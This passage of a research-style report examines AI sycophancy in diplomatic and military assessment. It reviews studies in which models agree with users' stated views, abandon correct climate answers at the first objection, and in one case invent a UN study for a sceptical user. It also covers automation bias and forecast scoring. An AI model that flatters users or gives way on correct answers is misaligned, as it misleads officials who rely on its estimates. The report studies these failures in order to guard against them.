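| A role | "I run the minister's peace initiative. How likely is a ceasefire within a month?" |
| An assumption inside the question | "How soon will the ceasefire take effect?" |
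| A hope and nothing else | "I badly want these talks to succeed. How likely is a ceasefire within a month?" |

A model can be right to change its estimate when an official states a view, because the official may know something that isn't in the file. Suppose officials say "a ceasefire is close" before 60% of successful talks and 40% of failed ones. The remark then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a model that put the chance of success at 30% should raise it to 39%. But if the official formed that view from a mediator's press conference that is already in the file, the model has already counted the evidence and should stay at 30%.

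An official's hope for a ceasefire is almost no evidence about whether one is coming, since the official would want it either way. A model's estimate should therefore stay the same when the prompt includes that hope, which makes hope a cleaner test of sycophancy than belief.

### Users who state a view

Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They had a model turn each question into ten statements of the same claim or its opposite, including "I believe that..." and "I am convinced that...". The questions and statements made 440 prompts, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models graded every answer for sycophancy from 0 to 15, adding up scores for flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults.

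Questions drew almost no sycophancy. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a higher sycophancy score were about 34 times as great for statements of all kinds as for questions. Adding "I believe" to a bare statement more than doubled the odds, while changing "believe" to "am convinced" raised them by only about a tenth. GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models and GPT-5 the least, and the odds of a higher score were almost five times as great for GPT-4o as for GPT-5. This fits with OpenAI saying it trained against sycophancy between the two, though newer models have since replaced all three.

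The 34-fold figure exaggerates the problem. A bare question contains nothing to agree with, so the answer will almost automatically score low on a rubric that counts excessive agreement. Dubois and colleagues also express the gap as 24 percentage points. If that means 24% of the scale, it is 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1. The ranking of the prompts is more believable than the size of the gaps between them.

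The study's questions also had no correct answers, so it measured tone and agreement. It does not show whether a model that warmly agrees that a deal is close would also give a higher probability that the deal will happen.

### Users who dispute a correct answer

Researchers can measure accuracy by disputing a model's correct answer, because they know what the model should have said. The largest recent example is *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026. The full study covered up to 33 models, nine datasets and 13 languages, according to Das's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026).

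The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly before any challenge. In a separate test of 15 models, researchers disputed the models' correct answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model backed down, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026).

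Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. This is the most damaging result in the study, because "I don't think that's right" contains no evidence about carbon dioxide. A detailed citation, even a fabricated one, might at least give a model that cannot look up the document some reason to change its answer.

The eight-in-ten figure is the share of lost correct answers that models abandon at the first objection. If a model starts with 90 correct answers out of 100 and loses 33 of them, it would lose about 26 at the first objection, or 29% of the original 90. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, described the result more loosely to UN News, saying that models reverse themselves in "eight out of 10 of these cases, when a user pushes back". A listener could take that to mean that 80% of objections succeed.

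The accounts also differ on how many models went as far as affirming a falsehood, such as the claim that something other than carbon dioxide mainly drives climate change. Global Issues reports that some of the models did, while Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that every model did.

An objection should hardly move a model on climate science, because the facts are well established and the model can draw on decades of published research. An estimate that a ceasefire has a 30% chance rests on one night's file, so models are unlikely to defend it more firmly than a textbook fact. An official could then raise the estimate just by expressing disappointment, and might take the new figure for a second opinion.

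EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that UNESCO linked the reversals to training that rewards agreement. This explanation is plausible, but the pushback test only compared answers before and after an objection. It did not compare models with and without such training, so it cannot show whether the training caused the reversals.

### Who is asking, and what the question assumes

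A model may also infer a preference from who the user is. The news outlet The Nerve describes a test of three chatbots by the campaign group Global Witness. Researchers introduced themselves as one of two invented people, either "April Peters", who trusted scientists and mainstream news, or "Harry Smith", a vaccine sceptic, and then asked about climate. All three chatbots gave Peters reasonably balanced information, but Grok and ChatGPT gave Smith very different answers. Grok recommended "a solid line-up of climate truth-tellers" and made up a UN study when asked about net zero.

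Recommending different commentators to different people could pass for personalization, but inventing a study could not. A chatbot may invent studies for any user, though, so showing that Smith's introduction was responsible would take many repeated conversations. The introductions also described the users' opinions at some length. Stating only an identity seems to have less effect, since a user's nationality barely shifted the answers in Abboud and colleagues' war scenarios. The effect of an official's job title is probably somewhere between that of a detailed introduction and that of a nationality, since "I run the peace initiative" suggests a preference more strongly than a nationality does.

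An official who reveals even less can still influence the answer if the question contains an assumption. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* isolates the effect of one of the smallest such cues, the tag question in its title, across 106 models. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) more bluntly asks models to confirm or disprove a claim, and to include or leave out supporting or challenging evidence. A model that returns only supporting evidence when asked to has followed the user's instructions. The result may be just as misleading as sycophancy, but the fault lies partly in the request.

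The earlier experiment with health queries that assumed a wrong answer is still the best evidence on how loaded questions affect factual accuracy. The forecasts of whether Washington "could" put diplomacy first, made on the eve of the Iran war, suggest the same problem in a crisis. The researchers did not say what they hoped for in either case.

### When only the hope changes

To test the ministry's problem most closely, researchers would give a model the same file and question each time and change only the hope the reader states. Very few published experiments, if any, seem to do this with summaries, forecasts or reviews of evidence. Several others are similar but change something else.

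*SyPS* (2026) compares neutral prompts with prompts that describe the same situation but express a wish for reassurance, for example "I really need you to tell me my view on this is reasonable." Because this sentence also states which answer to give, the model may treat it as an instruction. The situations are personal, such as whether the user behaved badly in a quarrel. They include no file of evidence to summarize and no later outcome against which to check the answer.

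Other researchers adapt a text to its reader. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) includes a test in which a model rewrites a summary for a different audience and may change which information it emphasizes. Much of this is useful, since a finance ministry may want a summary of ceasefire talks to open with sanctions, while a relief agency may want it to open with road access. Neither need is a reason to make a ceasefire sound more likely.

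*Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) tailors the explanation of a fact-check to the reader without changing the verdict. A model plays a reader with a certain age, education and openness to opposing evidence, then chooses among several explanations of the same verdict. A ministry could do something similar by having one model estimate the probability without any information about the reader and another adapt only the explanation. This would keep the estimate from being adjusted to suit the reader, but the second model could still surround a 30% estimate with encouraging prose.

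*JANUS* shows how a summary could lean toward what a user hopes. When models summarized for an institution with an aim, they slanted the wording while keeping nearly all the facts. But those models were assigned to write for the institution, so the result may not apply when a user only mentions a hope in passing.

Together these studies make it likely that a stated hope has some effect, but they don't establish its size. I would guess it affects wording more than numbers, because a model can change emphasis without contradicting anything in the file. The effect may also be close to zero in the newest models, as it nearly was for nationality. Finding no effect would be valuable, because a ministry could then concentrate on what goes into the file rather than on how officials phrase their prompts.

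### The military argument

Kwik (2025) argues in *Digital Yes-Men* that sycophantic AI would harm armed forces. In the short term it would strengthen biases that officers already have, and in the long term it would lead the whole organization to trust its systems too much.

The Asser Institute, where Jonathan Kwik works, gives the example of an assistant that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. Over time, officers may come to think a system is reliable because it seldom contradicts them, particularly if nobody checks the cases in which it agreed with them.

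Kwik recommends changing the models and training the people who use them. Developers can fine-tune a model on conversations in which someone challenges a mistaken assumption, or penalize inaccurate agreement. Officers can learn to avoid wording that leads a model to conform. Kwik considers training necessary because design alone can never eliminate sycophancy. Kwik also proposes procedures to limit the damage when both measures fail.

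*PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, made a similar case in June 2026, according to Liu in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The newspaper called sycophancy a "severe threat" to operations and warned that models could create "information cocoons" around commanders by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. It expected more miscalculations and collateral damage as generative AI spreads through command, intelligence and wargaming. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), published in an Indian military journal, also warns that AI could become "the commander's echo chamber". It adds that a system may generate an unexpected possibility and still fail to give it priority. A summary can similarly leave a delegate's refusal to its last clause.

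All of this is reasoning rather than measurement. Kwik uses the word "theorises" for the main claims in the abstract, and the Chinese and Indian articles are also arguments. Writers in rival militaries share the worry, but they start from the same civilian research on chatbots, so their agreement adds little evidence about what happens in a headquarters.

The argument also needs a comparison with human staff, who tell commanders what they want to hear, as the CIA's rewritten estimate of February to April 1963 shows. A model that gave way on a third of its correct answers would be a poor adviser, but it might still be better than a subordinate whose promotion depended on agreeing. Kwik's long-term harm seems the stronger part of the argument, because commanders know that subordinates have careers to protect and may discount their agreement, while a computer's agreement can look impartial.

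### Remedies, and a model that contradicts everyone

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. Dubois and colleagues compared this with rewriting the user's statement as a question, so that "I believe a deal is close" becomes "Is a deal close?" The reductions in sycophancy below are calculated from their coefficients.

| Remedy | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no remedy |
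|---|---|
| Tell the model to answer "without being sycophantic" | 46% lower |
| Have the model restate the claim as a question, then answer it | 62% lower |
| Have a separate model write the question and pass it on | 81% lower |

The last version presumably works best because the answering model receives only the question, without the user's opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had a much smaller effect. In a separate comparison, it lowered the odds by 21%, while the plain instruction lowered them by 50%.

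Under the rewriting prompt, the model repeats any input that is already a question, so an official's question "How soon will the ceasefire take effect?" would still assume that a ceasefire is coming. A ministry would need to extend the prompt so that the model first asks whether a ceasefire is likely. Officials could also reword their own questions, as Kwik's training proposal implies, but people often fail to notice when their own wording is slanted.

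Retraining can reduce a model's tendency to agree with users. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* describes training on artificial examples that teach a model that a user's opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Models trained this way repeated users' opinions less often and stopped agreeing with users about incorrect sums. The method worked best when the researchers removed examples about claims the model could not judge on its own. This makes it harder to apply to crisis assessments, where the model often can't know which claims are true.

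These remedies should not stop a model from changing its answer when the user is right. Dubois and colleagues cite Fanous and colleagues' distinction between regressive sycophancy, agreeing with a user who is wrong, and progressive sycophancy, agreeing with one who is right. The pushback test in the UNESCO study challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score.

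How much accuracy a model loses by refusing to change its answers depends on its users. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its users dispute 10 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. If the model always gives way, it ends up with 85 right, five fewer than if it had ignored them. If better-informed users dispute 3 right answers and 8 wrong ones, always giving way produces 95. Diplomats who know the delegates personally may well be in the second group, at least on some questions.

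The same applies to probabilities. If the evidence supports a 30% chance of a ceasefire, a model that answers 20% because the official sounds hopeful is too pessimistic. It might also answer 40% to an official who sounds gloomy, and the two errors would cancel out in an average over all users. Dubois and colleagues warn that aggressive remedies could make answers evasive or alter what a user meant, but they did not measure this. They also leave open whether the rewritten prompts keep answers factually accurate.

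Rewriting can also delete evidence. An official might type, "A delegate told me last night that they will accept the withdrawal line, and I'm convinced a deal is close." Reducing this to "Is a deal close?" removes both the official's conviction and the delegate's remark, which may be the best information anyone has. A safer rewrite would drop the conviction and keep the remark, with its source and date.

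## Trials of language models in intelligence analysis

The sycophancy experiments scored what models wrote. In a ministry, an analyst usually reads a model's text before the official does, and may catch a hopeful slant or pass it on with more authority than it deserves. The best test would have working analysts assess real crisis files, half of them with a model's help, and would compare their probability estimates with what happened. No published trial seems to have done this. Researchers have instead tested models alone on invented intelligence puzzles, asked officials how far they would trust AI, and given people a machine's advice while they forecast prices, identified aircraft or diagnosed patients.

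### Finding a hidden plot

In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) ran five models on three sets of 41, 111 and 50 fictional intelligence reports. The sets are popular in training and competitions. Some reports are clues to a plot and the rest are irrelevant. No report states the plot, so the solver has to infer it.

The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, summarized the reports well but rarely drew inferences from them. In one set of reports, a container ship called the Holland Queen is carrying a radioactive bomb from Amsterdam to Boston. The models repeated what the reports said about the ship without suggesting that its cargo might be dangerous. A memory system that grouped related evidence improved their scores, mostly on the largest set, but the models still did not identify the plot.

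The chatbot in the Chinese ship incident apparently made the opposite error when it inferred a nuclear cargo. These puzzles can't detect that tendency because each contains a real plot, so a model that suspected every ship would do well. A test for slant in either direction also needs files in which nothing is wrong.

The scoring was crude. Yousuf and colleagues measured how closely the models' accounts resembled the official solutions, and had GPT-4 rate them for relevance, coverage and thoughtfulness. BERTScore, a common similarity measure, gave one answer 0.81 against the correct solution and 0.79 against random text, so it could not be used to detect an optimistic slant. The models tested are also far behind current ones, and the researchers' early trial of OpenAI's o1 showed a substantial improvement.

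GPT-4 did better at forming hypotheses in a smaller test by Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* They gave it ten documents about a fictional terrorist attack and compared its answers with those of online crowd workers from an earlier study. The crowd found 17 of the relevant facts but only 4 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key. GPT-4 found 10 hypotheses but mentioned only 6 facts, none of them in full. When the researchers made it work step by step, it found 9 facts but fully covered only 3 hypotheses, down from 6. Analysts would find it hard to check a plausible hypothesis without the facts behind it.

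*Before the Action* (2026) applies a similar idea to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Fifteen models propose hypotheses for 988 cases, once unaided and once with a library of 12 techniques from a handbook for intelligence analysts. One technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists rival explanations and looks for evidence against each. Another model judges the results. This design can show whether a model proposes the discouraging explanation, but a model might list "the talks are collapsing" and still rate it very unlikely, which the test could detect only by asking for probabilities.

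### Confidence and speed

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned a study of how analysts should communicate AI's uncertainty to senior officials. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 people from government for the resulting Alan Turing Institute report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*. They also ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials received made-up outputs from an AI classifier.

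The officials scrutinized these outputs more than they would normally scrutinize intelligence. They were more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to explain their causes, and they wanted other sources to corroborate its output. The exercise measured their confidence but couldn't show whether they trusted the system too much or too little, because the outputs were fictitious and there were no real outcomes to compare them with. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful.

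Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce a model's technical measurements to its accuracy and past consistency, then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That suits a busy reader but hides the direction of the errors. A tool that usually overestimates the chance of a ceasefire could get the same rating as one that usually underestimates it. A note such as "this tool has tended to overestimate ceasefires" would be just as short and more useful.

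In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) examined how the service combines intelligence to find and track targets, and the risks of a hypothetical AI system. They argue that analysts can anticipate a system's errors if they understand the limits of its training data, and warn that analysts' skills may decline. This loss of skill matters for hopeful summaries because an analyst who no longer reads raw reports may lose the experience needed to notice that a file is unusually one-sided.

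Military experiments can easily reward speed over judgement. In July 2025 the Air Force brought operators and software developers together in Las Vegas for two weeks to make decisions faster and better. According to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the colonel leading the programme's team was enthusiastic about carrying out several kill chains (the sequence from finding a target to attacking it) at once. This measures throughput, so a staff that produced hopeful assessments twice as fast would do well on it. The foreword to the US Department of Defense's *Fighting with Data* (2026) likewise argues that the value of such systems depends on more than data volume and faster staff work.

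### Forecasting with a biased assistant

In a randomized trial reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people recruited online forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow good forecasting practice. A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

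Compared with the control group, average errors were 24% smaller among users of the careful assistant and 28% smaller among users of the biased one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out a question about Bitcoin, on which the careful assistant's users did badly, errors were 41% smaller with the careful assistant and 29% smaller with the biased one, and this difference was significant.

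The researchers also asked each assistant for its own forecasts. The table shows how far these were from the truth, followed by the average error of the people in each group. People's errors are measured in standard deviations of the control group.

| Quantity | Careful assistant's forecast | Biased assistant's forecast | Error, control | Error, careful assistant | Error, biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
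| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers online | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per US dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The assistant helped people even though all its forecasts were too high, probably because few people know even roughly how many flights operate in a day or how fast the Bitcoin network computes. Participants could enter any number, and some guesses were wildly wrong, so even a forecast 46% too high could be a great improvement. An official estimating the chance of a ceasefire can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The same assistant might therefore do harm with such an estimate, by pushing a sensible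 30% up to 60%.

Schoenegger and colleagues measured accuracy, which most studies of analysts' tools do not, but they scored each forecast by its distance from the true value, regardless of whether it was too high or too low. Their main results therefore can't show whether the biased assistant pulled people's forecasts upward. Calculating the average signed error from the same data would show this. However, a forecast that was too high would not necessarily be optimistic, because some of the quantities, such as the number of AI papers, are ones few people have hopes about. The comparison also doesn't show that either assistant was better than no assistant, because every participant had one.

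### Automation bias in an experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) measured automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using a guide to wing and tail shapes. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

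The researchers counted a trial as automation bias when a participant changed their answer to match wrong AI advice, even though the guide would have shown them the right answer. The cadets did this in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The trial totals appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex and skill at the task, are 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

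Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but the groups differed in other ways. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. In an earlier survey of 9,000 people, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

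The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure may overstate distrust, because the study counted anyone who did not change their answer as rejecting the advice. That probably includes many people who had already given the right answer.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though that adviser was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues treat this greater reliance as well-placed trust, which it often would be outside the experiment. Readers could likewise rely more on a crisis summary that carries a reassuring label, even if the summary is no better.

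The aircraft task is easier to check than a summary because the guide was on hand. An official who reads "the mediator reported progress" cannot see that the model left out the delegate's refusal. The experiment tested only errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice. A hopeful summary is more likely to cause an error of omission, where people fail to act because nothing in the summary alerts them.

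A medical trial is a closer comparison because the advice was text from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for one group. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, and the group with the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

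All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training did not make them immune. The study had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the course helped. A version of the study in which every inserted error made the patient's outlook seem better would test fairly directly for a hopeful slant.

### Compared with whom?

Human analysts and staff officers slant their reports too, as the Vietnam and Afghanistan cases showed. People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. In Kahn and colleagues' own experiment, people changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as from AI. A ministry should therefore compare an AI-assisted assessment with the one it would otherwise receive.

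This comparison has to include the reports that nobody would otherwise read. Participants in Hughes and colleagues' study said time pressure limits analysts to the sources that look most relevant. If an analyst has time for only 20 of the ministry's 200 reports and all 20 quote the mediator, a model that summarizes all 200 could still be an improvement even if its summaries were slightly too hopeful.

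The effect of using a model also depends on whom it replaces. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that on ForecastBench, which compares human and machine forecasters, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record) had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. The leading models it covers scored close to the public. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), the combined forecasts of people on the forecasting site Metaculus scored 0.084 on 568 questions, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 0.161 and 0.183. However, the models saw only each question and its background, while people could follow the news. Newer models have overtaken those in both comparisons, and neither comparison shows where a ministry's analysts would rank.

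Even a model that is more accurate than each analyst could leave the ministry worse off if everyone used it, because analysts who start from the same summary may all be too hopeful at once instead of making different mistakes that they can correct in one another. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch and found no significant effect, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

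The models may also have learned their errors from people. Spiro compared average bias in five subject areas and found that the errors people made before ChatGPT followed a pattern similar to the models'. With only five areas, the match narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Several models, separate judgements and dissent

Spiro's results suggest that consulting several models does little to correct a bias they share. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Averaging their estimates would still leave an overestimate of 11 points. This bias is optimistic only when "yes" is the hoped-for outcome.

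Spiro relies more on the average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, and concludes that the three act almost as one forecaster. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two people who picked probabilities at random, on questions that came true half the time, would have errors correlated at 0.75.

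Another practice is to have a person and a machine judge separately before either sees the other's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a simple version for yes-or-no questions. If the person and the machine agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. When everyone's errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is:

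$$\text{accuracy} = hm + h^2(1-m) + hm(1-h)$$

Here *h* is the chance that a person is right and *m* is the chance that the machine is right. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the procedure is right 83% of the time, compared with 78% for a majority vote of three people.

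Berger and colleagues then applied the rule to six existing sets of human and machine decisions, two of them geopolitical forecasts. The rule was more accurate than a three-person vote in all six, by 2 to 10 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the machine alone was more accurate than the rule in every set, because real errors are not independent. The test also reused old answers, so it doesn't show how analysts would behave if they knew a machine was checking them.

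The procedure can miss shared errors when the files are hopeful. If the analyst and the model have both read 150 versions of the mediator's remark, they may both predict a ceasefire, and the second person will never see the question. An agency could reduce this risk by giving the analyst and the model different material, or by sending some of the agreed answers to a second person anyway.

An intelligence agency could test whether analysts should write their own estimates before or after reading a language model's by randomly assigning them to one order or the other. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, similarly tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI on diagnoses. If the analysts who read the model's estimate first wrote estimates that were closer to it but no more accurate than the other group's, the agency would have good reason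 to require a human first draft.

There is less evidence on assigned dissent. Hughes and colleagues' interviewees suggested using AI to challenge assessments, but this is a proposal, not a result. Berger and colleagues' procedure offers a mechanical version, in which the agency sets the machine to answer "no" to every ceasefire question. A "yes" prediction then stands only if two people make it separately. If each person is right 70% of the time, whether or not a ceasefire is coming, and their errors are independent, the chance of predicting a ceasefire when none is coming falls from 30% to 9%. But the chance of predicting a ceasefire that does happen also falls, from 70% to 49%.

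A model that gives reasons for disagreeing might do better than a machine that always says no. Researchers could test this by showing half the analysts a model's best case against their estimate and comparing the changes in their estimates with the outcomes of the talks. The case files would have to include talks that succeeded, because in a set of only failed talks, a model that made all the analysts more pessimistic would appear to correct their optimism.

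## How to test an assessment for calibration and slant

To score an assessment, a tester has to know how likely its writer considers each outcome, which a phrase like "a ceasefire is possible" doesn't specify. American and British intelligence agencies assign numerical ranges to the words their analysts use for likelihood, and a ministry can require a model to use the same scales.

### Official words for likelihood

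The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, publishes the American scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts, publishes the British scale, the Probability Yardstick, in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

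| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
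| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

American analysts would call a 40% chance of a ceasefire "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility". Both terms are correct, but the British one sounds more hopeful, and a model that summarizes allied reports could report the difference in vocabulary as a disagreement.

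The bands are also wide. A model could raise its estimate from 57% to 78% and still write "likely" on the American scale, so a tester should record the percentage as well as the word. PHIA prefers words in finished reports because a figure such as 55% can look more precise than the evidence allows. A ministry with the same concern can log the number and leave it out of the report.

Both countries separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst might write: "A ceasefire within a month is unlikely. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because most of the reports trace back to one mediator." ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing the two. A model that shortens the example to "low confidence in a ceasefire" makes this confusion, because it presents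 a statement about thin evidence as a pessimistic forecast.

The rules on confidence grew partly out of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which contained unexplained confidence language, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports express uncertainty properly, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

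Likelihood and confidence need different tests. A tester can compare likelihoods with outcomes. In PHIA's scheme, confidence partly reflects how easily a judgement could change, so a model's low-confidence estimates should move more than its high-confidence ones when new reports arrive. If they don't, its confidence labels don't show which estimates are more likely to change.

### What the words mean to a model

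Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what percentage each of 11 expressions of probability conveys, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give the other expressions higher numbers. The widest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%.

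If an analyst writes "a ceasefire is possible" and means 37%, a model that converts the word into a number may report an even chance. It would do the same with "a collapse is possible", so the upward shift makes whichever outcome the sentence names seem more likely. The shift was about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues consider this difference only suggestive.

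They also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. A ministry could easily repeat this check with its own official scale.

All of these words appeared without context. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which models assigned the same word a higher probability when it described a statement they already treated as true. People do this too, but much less. A model already inclined to predict a deal might therefore read a diplomat's "likely" as stronger than the diplomat meant it.

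The words models use to express confidence also need checking. For *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 115 expressions and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 use such expressions when answering science, medical and maths questions. They then checked whether the ratings predicted which answers were right. The ratings did so better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school maths.

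Duan and colleagues then fitted new values for the words from each model's own record of right and wrong answers. A ministry could do the same with forecasts. If 45% of the truces that a model rated "likely" took place, readers should take its "likely" to mean about 45%. It would need many resolved forecasts and would have to repeat the work for each new model. Upgrades don't always bring a model's understanding of these words closer to its readers'. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's readings of 17 such words were closer to people's than GPT-4's were.

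### Scoring for direction as well as accuracy

Suppose a model gives each of ten hoped-for local truces a 60% chance, and three of them happen. Its signed bias is 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30, so its forecasts were too high by 30 percentage points on average. For the Brier score, the three truces that happened contribute (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 each and the seven that didn't contribute (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 each, for a total of 3.00 and an average of 0.30. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21.

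A tester can learn more by splitting the Brier score into three parts, after grouping the forecasts by the probability they state:

$$B = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{x}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar{x}_k-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Group *k* contains *n*ₖ forecasts with probability *p*ₖ, and *x̄*ₖ is the share of its events that happened. *x̄* is the share across all *n* events. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, so a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

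All ten forecasts in the example are 60%, so there is one group. Reliability is (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09. Resolution is 0, because a forecaster who gives every truce the same chance has not distinguished between them. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.30. The table compares this with three other ways of forecasting the same ten truces.

| Forecasts | Signed bias | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
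|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for all ten | +0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 30% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0% for all ten | −0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% for five, of which three happen, and 10% for five that don't | +0.05 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.125 |

If 30% of truces hold, a forecaster who gives every truce a 60% chance of holding gets the same Brier score as one who gives every truce no chance. The score's three components (reliability, resolution and uncertainty) are also the same. Only the signed bias, the average forecast minus the observed rate, distinguishes the two forecasters, because it is +30 percentage points for the optimist and −30 for the pessimist.

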